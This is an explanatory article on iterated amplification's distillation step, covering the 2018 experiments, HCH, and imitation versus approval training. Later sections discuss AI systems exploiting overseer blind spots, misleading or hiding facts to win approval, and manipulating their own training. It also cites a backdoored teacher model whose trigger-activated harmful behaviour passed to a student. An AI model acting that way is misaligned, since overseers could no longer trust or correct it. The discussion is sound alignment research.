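# Predicting Amplified Judgments: The Distillation Step in Iterated Amplification

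## What iterated amplification is and what its distillation step predicts

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on questions that a person cannot answer well alone. A person works on a question with the help of several copies of the current model. A new model then learns to predict, in a single step, the answer this slow collaboration produced. Copies of the new model help the person with further questions, and the cycle repeats. The prediction step is called distillation, by analogy with training a small neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one.

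Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out iterated amplification in blog posts from 2016 onward. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reported the first experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They had in mind tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Most training needs a signal for each example, such as a correct label, a game score or a person's rating. For tasks like these, a single person can neither do the work nor judge whether someone else has done it well.

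### Choosing between two transit designs

The 2018 paper uses the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. One could train an AI to imitate people's judgments about which design is better, but those judgments may be far from the best available. One could train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Iterated amplification starts instead from one person, the overseer (H), whose considered judgment the training aims to capture. The overseer can use several copies of the AI being trained, the model (X).

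The overseer hands out subquestions: which of the two designs is more useful, which has the lower total cost, and which risks in each design deserve a closer look. A separate copy of X answers each one, and the overseer uses their answers to reach a final answer, called the verdict. This slow procedure, carried out by the overseer and the copies together, is the amplified process, Amplify(X).

The subquestions can be broken down further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders each design would serve badly, how much capacity it would have on key routes, how often it would break down and how long people would wait. Total cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and estimating it requires weighing money spent now against money spent later. For that, the overseer needs the interest rate on the city's debt, the return on other uses of the money, and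 a view on how much the city should care about later years for their own sake.

The same list includes a matter of fact, interest rates, and a matter of values, the city's patience. The overseer makes more value judgments when combining the subanswers, such as how to weigh shorter waits against a damaged streetscape and what kinds of risk are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these judgments while learning to make competent decisions. However, the training data does not separate them from the facts. X learns about a preference only through its effect on the verdicts, so it could get every engineering estimate right and still learn the wrong trade-off.

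The split into subquestions can be clumsy. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one copy, their verdict is still a useful target for X to learn from.

### The first two rounds

At first X answers at random, so the overseer ignores its answers to subquestions and in effect works alone. Working alone, the overseer can answer a small question, such as the yearly interest on a construction loan, but can make little more than an educated guess about which of the two designs to choose. X then trains on pairs of questions and verdicts until it can produce the verdict directly from the question. This training is called distillation, and the trained X is the distilled model. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round.

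A fast judgment is a person's answer after a few seconds, and a slow judgment is the same person's answer after longer thought or research. Even in the first round, the distilled model has to give the slow judgment in a single fast step.

Accounts of the scheme differ on how capable the model is after the first round. Cotra's (2018) summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which gave the scheme its common abbreviation, IDA, assumed that the first trained model would be a nearly human-level personal assistant. A commenter objected that this was misleading and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. In the 2018 paper, X begins more modestly, by copying the simple answers that the overseer can give without help.

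In the second round, the copies help somewhat. To compare the maintenance costs of the two designs, the overseer can have one copy estimate track repairs, another estimate vehicle repairs, and a third estimate what comparable systems spend. When a subanswer matters a lot, the overseer can put the same subquestion to several copies and compare their replies. Combining fallible copies so that the group fails less often than one copy is called reliability amplification. The overseer's verdict should now be somewhat better than an unaided one, and X trains to predict it from the question, without seeing the subquestions or replies.

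By the third round, a copy of X can answer "compare the maintenance costs" in one step, and the overseer can spend the time on total cost. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, puts the sequence into one line. In the present notation, with X[n] for the model after round n, it reads:

X[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(X[n]))

The same person is the overseer in every round. Treating amplification and distillation as separate steps is a simplification. The 2018 experiments ran them at the same time, so X was trained toward a target that changed as X improved.

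X sees only questions and answers, so it need not reach its answers the way the overseer does. Christiano and colleagues considered this a strength, because solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But it also means that sensible-looking steps by the overseer offer no assurance about what happens inside X, so trust in X has to be based on how well its answers match the overseer's.

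### What the full tree would cost

The overseer trains a model because splitting questions until each piece is easy produces too many pieces. Suppose every question splits into two subquestions, and this continues for ten levels. The bottom level then holds 2^10, or 1,024, questions, and the whole tree holds 2,047. In a May 2018 presentation, the non-profit Ought, which studied this kind of divided reasoning with human participants, suggested limiting each person's piece of work to 15 minutes. At that rate, one verdict on the transit designs would take about 512 hours. With twenty levels, the tree has more than two million questions, and each of the many verdicts that training needs would take about sixty years of work around the clock.

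Automating the easy steps is not enough to make the procedure practical. Ought argued that when the number of actions grows exponentially, even a system that handled 90 percent of them would leave too many. In the tree of twenty levels, the remaining tenth is about 210,000 questions. The procedure has to eliminate whole branches at a time, and distillation does this by replacing everything beneath a subquestion with one call to X.

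In each round, the overseer splits a question only once and makes two calls to X, yet the reasoning behind X's answers gets one level deeper. X[1] stands in for one person, X[2] for three (the overseer and two assistants), and X[3] for seven. A commenter on Cotra's summary gave the general figure of 2^n − 1 people after n rounds. After eleven rounds, X would answer in one call a question that would take 2,047 separate pieces of work with the ten-level tree, without anyone having had to build the tree.

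That result requires every distillation to be perfect, which Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) considered unlikely in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. They used multiplication as a toy case. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only trivial products remain. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when it trains on correct answers. They wrote that, in general, no one can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. They did not think this ruled out the method, since many useful AI systems only approximate a computation that would take too much compute to run. But it does make some distillation error normal, where distillation error is the share of questions on which the distilled model's answer differs from the verdict it was trained to predict.

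### The amplified process and HCH

The obvious standard for a distilled model is the amplified process from the same round. Fidelity is how closely the model's answers match that process's verdicts, including on rare and unfamiliar questions. A model may agree with the overseer on a thousand ordinary bus routes but disagree on the one proposal that would cut off a hospital, and an average over common questions would barely reflect that disagreement. Cotra included a similar condition among the scheme's requirements, that distillation must produce a much faster agent that behaves as the overseer would have, without losing important parts of what the overseer values. One can at least test fidelity directly, by running Amplify(X) on a question and comparing its verdict with the distilled model's answer.

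A second standard is an ideal that nobody can run, in which an overseer can consult a perfect copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano named this HCH in January 2016, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the most precise account he had of a person's enlightened judgment. Applied to the transit designs, HCH is the comparison the overseer would reach if someone with the overseer's own values carefully considered every subquestion, down to the smallest. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues similarly hoped that training would end with an agent that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

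A model can accurately predict the amplified judgments of its own round and still fall far short of HCH. Suppose that after the fifth round, every copy of X underestimates one design's maintenance costs by 20%. The overseer has no independent figures, so they add up the copies' estimates and prefer that design. If X[6] then learns to predict this verdict exactly, its distillation error is zero, but its answer is still wrong by the standard of HCH because the verdict relied on the copies' low estimates.

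Christiano distinguishes a system that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same system from one that predicts HCH itself. He expected the first to make worse predictions in general, but it is much easier to build because it can learn from the person's replies. Iterated amplification trains this first kind of system. Its closeness to HCH then has to be inferred from its fidelity in each round, together with an argument about how the rounds connect. Even a perfect match with HCH would reproduce the overseer's blind spots, so meeting either standard would not guarantee that the chosen transit design is the better one.

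### Expert Iteration, AlphaGo Zero and the missing result

Two game-playing systems run nearly the same loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The slow "expert" is a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The fast "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the search's choices. The trained network then guides the next search towards promising moves. Anthony and colleagues likened the pair to deliberate and intuitive thinking in people, which improve each other.

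One turn of this loop can work very well. After training on 400,000 positions, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A search guided by that network won 97 percent of games against the unguided version, while doubling the simulations in an unguided search raised its win rate only to 56 percent.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), follows the same pattern, as Christiano (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. One function, p, learns to predict the move that the program will choose after 1,600 steps of tree search, so as to bypass the search. Another, v, learns to predict which player will win. Replacing p with a question-answering model, and the tree search with splitting and recombining questions, gives iterated amplification.

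Nothing in the transit example corresponds to v. A game of Go or Hex ends with a winner under rules that neither the search nor the network can alter, and training uses that result. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the paper, Christiano and Amodei wrote that Expert Iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. In the transit example, only the way the overseer splits the question and weighs the replies determines what counts as a good comparison.

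A final result, such as a win or loss, also makes prediction errors easier to interpret. With 100,000 training positions, the networks in Hex failed to predict the search's chosen move about 47 percent of the time. Many of these misses may be between moves of similar strength, and playing games and counting wins shows how much they weaken play. An overseer who learns that the distilled model departs from the verdict on some share of transit questions has no win count to show how much those errors matter.

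Readers raised this point when Christiano's 2017 post reappeared in 2019. Charlie Steiner argued that the winner of a game keeps p tied to reality, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. This worry was part of his motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter suggested that iterated amplification is also grounded, in the questions a person answers with no help. Steiner accepted that for collecting training data, but noted that a simulated game of Go has a real winner even when both sides play badly. A poor answer from a copy of X gives no comparable signal.

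AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, compares the overseer's role in iterated amplification with that of search in AlphaGo Zero. Retraining AlphaGo Zero's network loses some of what the search achieved, but the next search more than makes up the loss, partly by exposing positions that the network had valued wrongly. In iterated amplification, the overseer has to make that repair. On this view, distillation may do some damage each time, as long as the next amplification can correct it. But the overseer relies on copies of the damaged model to make the correction, and no game result will expose a mistake that the overseer overlooks, so it is unclear whether fidelity survives many rounds.

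## Training the distilled model: the 2018 procedure and its results

Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether X could learn from a target that moves as X improves, with no outside score to hold it in place. They used supervised learning, in which a model sees questions paired with target answers and adjusts until its own answers match. All the answers X trained on came from the amplified process.

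### Four processes running at once

Each question in the experiments came with a context, the body of facts that the question is about. In the transit example, the context could be a hundred-page design document, and the question could be which risks deserve a closer look. X reads the whole context, but the overseer (H) can only look up single facts in it. These lookups always return the correct fact. H has to learn anything else from X.

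The training program runs four processes in parallel:

1. It draws a question, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion, sees X's reply, asks another, and gives a verdict after a fixed number of subquestions. The program saves a transcript of the question, every subquestion and reply, and the verdict.
2. A second model, H', trains on the transcripts to predict each decision that H made, including the subquestions and the verdict.
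3. The program draws many more questions and puts H' in H's place, with X still answering the subquestions. It keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X trains on these question-answer pairs, so that it can give the answer directly.

The procedure uses H' because X needs far more examples than a person could supply. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples on these tasks. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 19 years of nonstop work to give ten million.

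H' needs much less data because it has less to learn. When the question is about maintenance costs, H' has to learn that the overseer asks about track repairs, vehicle repairs and comparable systems, and then combines the replies. X answers those sub-questions, so H' does not have to learn what track repairs cost.

H' also has to keep training for as long as X does. At the start, X's replies are random, so the transcripts only show how H copes with useless replies. Later most of the replies are right, and H starts to rely on them. An H' trained only on the early transcripts would have no examples of H using a sensible reply, so the program keeps recording H and updating H' until training ends.

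This arrangement adds a second place where the overseer's judgment can be lost, because X trains on the verdicts of H' working with X, not those of H. If H' gives the damaged streetscape slightly less weight than the overseer does, X could match every pair in its training data and still have the wrong weight. Finding this error would require comparing H' with H directly. The 2018 experiments were a weak test for this problem, because H followed a simple fixed rule in each task.

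Evans and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a single model learns to answer questions, split them and combine the replies.

### A worked example

One of the 2018 tasks, permutation powering, is small enough to work by hand. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and never sends two items to the same place. Take eight items and this rule:

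1→3, 2→7, 3→5, 4→8, 5→2, 6→1, 7→4, 8→6

These eight facts are the context. The question is which item you reach if you start at item 1 and apply the rule 13 times. If σ is the rule, the answer is σ^13(1).

H splits a question of this kind in half. To take an even number of steps, one takes half of them and then the same number again. An odd number needs one extra step at the end. For 13 steps, H does the following:

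- H asks X for σ^6(1), and X replies 8.
- H asks X for σ^6(8), and X replies 7.
- H looks up where the rule sends 7, and finds 4.
- H gives the verdict 4.

X then trains on the pair "σ^13(1)" and "4", without the intermediate results, 8 and 7. X could supply those results because it had already trained on six-step questions, whose answers came from two three-step questions. H can answer a three-step question without X by looking up three facts in a row (1 goes to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 2).

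With distillation, H needs two replies from X and at most one lookup, however many steps the question has. Without it, H would have to follow every branch down to single lookups, which takes one lookup per step, or 63 for a 63-step question.

X does not have to copy this method. In the example, the rule leads back to item 1 after eight steps, so 13 steps end in the same place as five. X receives all eight facts and could learn to use this shortcut, but H sees only one fact at a time and cannot notice it.

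In the experiments the permutation grew to 64 items, and the questions asked for between 2 and 63 steps.

### What kept the training stable

X can only help with subquestions that resemble its training questions, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. Christiano and colleagues had the program choose one of five bands (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 steps) and then a number within it. Each band received a fifth of the questions. Halving any number of steps leads to the band below, so X trained on every subquestion that H could ask. If the program had drawn the number of steps evenly between 2 and 63, about half of the questions would have asked for 32 steps or more, and only 3 percent for two or three steps, although every longer question depends on those.

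The distribution also determines how X divides its limited capacity between kinds of question. The researchers could write down a suitable distribution in advance for the five puzzles, but nobody could do this for the transit designs. One would start with the questions of interest and then add the subquestions that overseers turn out to ask, such as those about interest rates, vehicle repairs and waiting times. Christiano and colleagues left this work to the designer of a future system.

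Another difficulty is that X produces part of its own training data. If one update makes X worse, its next replies to subquestions get worse too, and so do the answers it trains on. To reduce this effect, the program answered subquestions with an averaged copy of X, which blends its versions over roughly the last 1,000 batches (a batch is the group of examples used for one update). Early experiments suggested that the averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning. Q-learning, a method that predicts future rewards partly from its own earlier predictions, uses a similar technique.

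The program also used a curriculum that began with puzzles of size 8 and raised the size, up to 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 percent of the pairs in its data. Half of the questions were at the current size and the rest were mostly smaller. X's accuracy fell each time the size went up. Supervised learning on correct answers also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, so the need for one is not specific to iterated amplification.

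The 85 percent threshold measures agreement with the amplified process, so one could apply it to questions with no known answer, such as the choice between transit designs. But X would pass if it agreed with a mistaken process. It could also pass while failing on an entire kind of question, as long as that kind makes up less than 15 percent of the data.

Finally, H could answer "?" when X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path task, for example, X has to give the distance between two points in a network. H asks X for the first point on the path and then checks whether a link to that point exists. If there is none, H returns "?" without calculating a distance from that point. The program excluded these answers when it measured X against the 85 percent threshold, because they are easy to predict and X could otherwise have advanced to harder puzzles by learning to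 predict "?".

The "?" only helps with errors that H can see. If X names a point that is linked but lies on a longer route, the check does not catch the error.

### Results on the five tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five tasks. For each task, the table gives the question X had to answer, how H split it, and how many times the program called on H during training.

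| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k steps? | Two halves, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64, where most depend on two earlier ones? | Find the values of the two earlier variables, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
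| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to, over all six-digit binary inputs that fit a pattern with some places open? | Fill the first open place with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

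On all five tasks, X came close to the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, with at most a modest slowdown. Throughout training, X scored somewhat below the amplified process it was imitating. In its announcement, OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, and the result met that goal.

Iterated amplification mainly reduces how much an expert has to provide. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousand times fewer. X still learned from at least as many examples, but H' and the averaged copy of X produced all the answers. By the end of training, each batch held 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions each, for a total of 3,200 or 6,400 questions, and a run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches.

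Producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them, which roughly doubled the computation per question. To answer one question, the program ran X and H' between 3 and 10 times each. X then trained on the resulting pair about 10 times before the program discarded it. The researchers ran the two jobs in parallel, so training took no more elapsed time. They also had X process each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

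The comparison involves two different kinds of expert effort. A labelled example is the solution to a whole problem, while a call to H is one use of a simple rule, with free and correct lookups. Christiano and colleagues expected the advantage to carry over to realistic tasks because they considered splitting a question strictly easier than solving it without X. They also expected such tasks to need many more examples, since H' might have to be a high-quality language model before it could predict a person's decisions. The experiments don't show how much of the thousandfold saving would remain on those tasks.

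### What the experiments cannot show

The experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person as H, and it always split a given kind of question by the same rule. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. OpenAI planned to involve people later and described the work as preliminary.

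Each task also had a correct answer that a computer could calculate, so the researchers could check X's accuracy, which would be impossible for the questions that iterated amplification is meant for. This also removed value judgments from the problem. Permutation tasks involve no trade-offs like the one between shorter waits and a damaged streetscape, so X could not learn the wrong trade-off.

The researchers also knew how to split every question before training began, and the subquestions closely resembled the original. For example, a question about 13 steps became two questions about 6 steps. By contrast, a comparison of transit designs raises questions of engineering, finance and ethics, and a single model would have to answer all of them. Evans and colleagues proposed testing this next by training one model on many kinds of splitting.

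The experiments also provide little evidence about fidelity on rare or unfamiliar questions. The test puzzles were new to X but no larger than the ones it had trained on, and performance can drop sharply outside that range. Evans and colleagues cite a standard model that correctly answered 76 percent of high-school mathematics problems within the range of its training data and 50 percent of those beyond it. That model had trained on correct answers, so amplification did not cause the drop. Whether iterated amplification would reduce or increase the drop remained an open question.

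X learned only by copying the amplified process's answers. Christiano and colleagues thought that, for many important uses, a model would more likely learn a score from that process and then train to raise it.

### The limit on what one call can do

X could learn to solve all of the 2018 puzzles in a single call, but a model will not be able to learn every slow procedure this way. In the multiplication example, which Evans and colleagues described but did not run, a small network fails even when it trains on correct answers. Iterated amplification would generally make learning harder still, because the model would train on its own answers, some of which would be wrong.

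The underlying problem is that a call to X performs a fixed amount of computation, so if there is no shorter route to the answer, one call cannot do all the work in a large tree of subquestions.

Some questions have a shorter route, and permutation powering is one of them. Once a network has worked out where two steps lead from every item, it can combine those results to find where four steps lead, then eight, and so on, so the number of stages grows much more slowly than the number of steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studied a related task, following a chain of k links, using transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. It found that the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of k. Six doublings are enough to pass 63 steps, and X in the 2018 experiments had six layers for reading the context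 and three for answering questions. This probably helps to explain why permutation powering went well.

Researchers suspect that other computations have no such route. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that answers directly can carry out only as many sequential steps as it has layers, but if it writes down intermediate steps, it can carry out as many as it writes. They tested tasks that experts believe are inherently sequential, such as repeatedly squaring a number or combining a long series of different permutations. Transformers that answered directly needed very many layers or failed, while fairly shallow ones succeeded when they wrote out the steps.

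One of the 2018 tasks, finding the shortest path between two points in a network, is close to this boundary. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether any path connects two points. If a widely held but unproven conjecture is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer this in one pass once the network is large enough. Finding the shortest path is at least as hard, since the answer also shows whether a path exists. X learned the shortest-path task with 64 points, but this does not guarantee that the same X could learn it with many more.

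Multiplication is a weaker case than it first appears. Amiri and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle multiply in one pass. In practice, training rarely finds the solution, because changing almost any input digit changes the answer, and transformers have trouble learning such functions.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, show how large the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns in training. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model trained only on questions and correct answers got fewer than 1 percent right, and one with 12 layers did no better. A model with only two layers got every answer right when its training data first included the worked steps and then removed them a few at a time, until it produced the product directly from the question. The model without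 worked steps learned the digits at either end of the product but never the four in the middle, which depend on many partial results at once.

Failure alone does not show which of the two problems a model has. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. It knew the products of single digits and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but its training format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. The paper attributes the failure to too few layers, but the two-layer model of Bai and colleagues suggests that the same network might have succeeded with different training.

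*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine several facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but they need a lot of training data, and more layers as the chains of facts get longer.

The model that failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment trained the same way X does, on questions paired with final answers. X has one advantage, which is that it also trains on the subquestions as separate questions, and this may make the larger questions easier to learn. But the 2018 procedure discards the worked steps in the transcripts before X trains.

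If a verdict cannot fit into one call, better training will not help, and the choice is between an approximate answer and the slow process. Evans and colleagues point to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Its network does not play perfectly, but it plays impressively in a single call and much better with search. A distilled model could be useful in the same way if the overseer can tell which questions still need the slow process.

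## Choosing the training signal: answers, scores or reasoning steps

When a verdict is too complicated for X to reproduce in one call, training still pushes X towards some other answer, which depends on the training signal. In the 2018 experiments, X imitated the amplified process's final answers, but Christiano did not consider this essential. In the comments on William Saunders's 2019 post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, he wrote that he usually describes reinforcement learning as the intended way to distill. With this method, X would try out answers, and training would make those that the amplified process scored highly more likely. X could also learn from the recorded steps, the subquestions and replies that led to each verdict.

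### The three objectives

For a question q, let p_X(a | q) be the probability that X gives the answer a.

To imitate answers, one runs the amplified process on q, saves the verdict v, and adjusts X so that v becomes more likely. Training minimizes

loss = − average of log p_X(v | q)

over many questions and verdicts. The loss is lowest when X gives each answer exactly as often as the amplified process does.

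To learn from scores, X proposes an answer a. The overseer, with the help of copies of X, then decides how good a is as an answer to q and gives it a number, s(q, a). Training maximizes

reward = average of s(q, a), with a drawn from X's own answers

A standard method, REINFORCE, changes X after each proposal by

s(q, a) × gradient of log p_X(a | q)

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust X to make the answer *a* more likely, so answers with high scores become more likely and the others less likely. X writes its answers one word at a time. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described every word as receiving zero reward except the last, which receives the score for the whole answer.

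To imitate steps, X trains on the transcript. If z1 to zn are its entries in order, ending with the verdict, training minimizes

loss = − average of [log p_X(z1 | q) + log p_X(z2 | q, z1) + … + log p_X(zn | q, z1, …, zn−1)]

In the 2018 experiments, H' was trained on the overseer's decisions in a similar way, but X was not. If X learns the reasoning steps, it has to write them out before it answers. This makes each call slower but lets X do sequential work that does not fit into a single pass.

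The signals also differ in how much of the overseer's time they need. Suppose a verdict on the two transit designs takes eight hours. Those hours produce one question-answer pair, which X can train on repeatedly, and a transcript, so recording the steps takes no extra time. Scoring a finished comparison may take much less than eight hours, but every new answer needs its own score, and X's answers change as it trains. Once a model like H' has learned from enough examples of any of these signals, it can produce most of the answers, steps or scores in the overseer's place.

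It is uncertain whether scores save time overall. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) cites the common view that judging behavior is easier than producing it, which would make approval the richer signal. He also notes that a powerful language model could measure the distance between X's answer and the verdict, and that this distance might be a rich signal too.

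### A harmful answer in one run out of a hundred

Suppose the overseer and the copies of X usually recommend a sound transit plan, but in 1 percent of runs recommend one that cuts off the hospital. An X that imitates them perfectly will also recommend the harmful plan 1 percent of the time.

The loss favors copying the process's failure rate. If X gives the harmful plan 1 percent of the time, its average loss is about 0.056. If it does so only 0.1 percent of the time, the loss rises to about 0.070, so further training pushes the safer model back towards 1 percent. The imitation loss does not reduce the process's own failure rate, but voting among several copies could reduce it before X copies it.

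Ordinary tests can also miss rare failures. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher model a hidden harmful behavior that appeared only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. A student model trained to match the teacher picked up this behavior, while getting better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. The attack needed both a compromised teacher and training prompts that contained the trigger, so the experiment does not show that such behavior arises by accident.

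Now suppose X learns from scores between 0 and 1. The overseer gives the harmful plan 0 in 99 percent of evaluations and mistakenly gives it 1 in the rest, so its average score is 0.01. If the sound plan averages 0.9, the mistakes barely affect the comparison, and X learns to recommend the sound plan almost every time. Christiano argued in 2016 that an overseer who fails 1 percent of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, but he added that imperfect training could still leave some chance of a bad decision.

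This protection works only if the overseer's mistakes are occasional. Suppose a third plan has inflated passenger forecasts that the overseer never catches, so it always scores 1. The amplified process would recommend this plan only once in 10,000 runs, and a perfect imitator would do the same. But if X is trained on scores, each time it proposes this plan, the plan scores higher than the sound one, and X becomes more likely to propose it again. If training continues long enough, X will recommend it almost every time.

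Wei Dai raised this objection under the 2019 post. William_S agreed that it was a problem and hoped that the overseer could put more computation into checking each answer as the number of answers tried in training grew, but nobody had shown that this would work.

### Christiano's case against pure imitation

Christiano set out his objection in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his AI control blog. It discusses a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. This is attractive because a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. If the user is not good enough at the task, the copycat can imitate an amplified user instead.

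A machine may be unable to do exactly what the person does. Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does this. If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5 percent of the time, so by many natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is to fail every time. The log loss gives the same result, because slow success never appears in the person's record and the robot gains nothing by making it more likely.

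In the transit example, suppose the amplified process gives a detailed comparison in 95 percent of runs and otherwise reports that it cannot decide. X may be unable to produce the detailed comparison in one call, but it can easily report that it cannot decide. A short, rough comparison would be more useful, but the process never gives one, so imitation does not reward it. The 2018 experiments excluded "?" answers from X's accuracy threshold to guard against a related problem.

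Replying to Wei Dai, Christiano said that imitating an amplified agent was the main case he had in mind. Each round makes the amplified process more capable, so an X of fixed size will eventually be unable to keep up. Other participants noted that X could also fall short because it had too little data or its training got stuck. According to one participant's summary, this problem was an important reason Christiano and Ought moved from imitation towards approval.

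*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found a similar problem in a mathematical model of training a small network to resist deliberately altered inputs. A teacher that relied on a feature the student could not represent was less effective at training it, and the teacher's own performance was not the cause.

One commenter suggested that the overseer could simplify its verdicts, as an adult does when teaching a child, and make them harder only while X kept learning. Arbital's post favors training X to maximize an objective, such as a rater's score for how well X reproduces the intended behavior, although Christiano also wanted to look for ways to fix direct imitation.

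### Limiting how far X may move from imitation

Christiano offered Wei Dai a partial remedy for answers that exploit the overseer. X could learn from scores, but with a limit on how far it may move from an attempted imitation of the process. One way to write this is to maximize

average of s(q, a) − β × KL(p_X, p_imitation)

The KL divergence measures how far X's answers have moved from the imitator's, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best X then gives each answer with a probability proportional to p_imitation(a | q) × exp(s(q, a)/β). For the three transit plans, this works out as follows:

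| Plan | Average score | Imitation only | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 98.99% | 99.97% | 31% |
| Cuts off the hospital | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% | almost 0 |
| Inflated forecasts | 1 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% |

With β = 0.1, the scores almost eliminate the harmful plan, and X still rarely recommends the plan with inflated forecasts. With β = 0.01, X recommends the inflated plan more than half the time. A designer would have to choose β without knowing which answers fool the overseer.

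Christiano also mentioned quantilizing, which means choosing at random from the imitator's highest-scoring answers instead of taking the best one. If X draws from the top 10 percent, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under imitation, so the inflated plan would appear at most 0.1 percent of the time.

Neither method solves the block-stacking problem. If the attempted imitation almost always fails, keeping X close to it makes X fail too. The limit on how far X can move from the imitation has to be loose enough for X to find the slow approach that succeeds, but loosening it also makes it easier for X to find answers that exploit the overseer.

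Christiano thought these methods were tricky but might help. He mainly argued that the overseer's weaknesses needed fixing anyway. Searching many possible actions for the one with the highest score is a good algorithm, and he expected a competitive system would have to use it. Amplification also searches for good answers, through the people involved, so it can run into the same weaknesses without any reinforcement learning.

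Wei Dai replied that a search by the overseer is probably safer, because the overseer knows the particular question and can decide how many options to consider and which to avoid, while a training algorithm follows rules its designer set in advance for every question. Christiano mostly hoped to make the amplified process harder to fool than a single person. But he had written that even if this worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person, not those that training introduced into X.

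### The case for imitation

Hubinger argues for imitation by asking what each method would produce with unlimited data, computation and model size. Imitation would produce HCH, which contains people but no models. Designers can choose and instruct these people, so one can reason about what they would do, although they might still make mistakes or follow a bad policy.

When the training signal is approval, the limit is generally a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than HCH. Each model tries to maximize the approval of a person who consults an older model. Trusting this tree would require knowing how all of these models behave. They could win approval by misleading the people or hiding facts from them, which would also make it harder for the overseer to inspect X.

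The overseer could write a verdict before seeing X's answer and then score only how close the two are. Hubinger notes this could bring the limit back to HCH. Elsewhere he doubted it would work in practice, since seeing X's answer could still change how the overseer judges it.

He also gives the strongest reason to prefer approval, which is that people may recognize good ideas they would never have had themselves. But some bad ideas, such as a transit plan with inflated forecasts, are convincing at first. If their flaws take years to appear, approval would seem a better training signal than it is.

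Imitation has a similar weakness if X considers how its replies affect later training. X could then give the overseer simpler and less useful replies to make the overseer's verdicts easier to predict. Hubinger suggests checking that X considers only the current answer.

In his post, William_S argues that imitation can learn faster when X starts from good human data, because X does not have to discover good answers by trial and error. Imitation may also be less surprising, because it uses only processes that people have demonstrated. Training on scores may work better when the initial data is poor or X cannot reproduce the demonstrations exactly. He was most optimistic about combining the two, but still found pure imitation useful for reasoning about safety.

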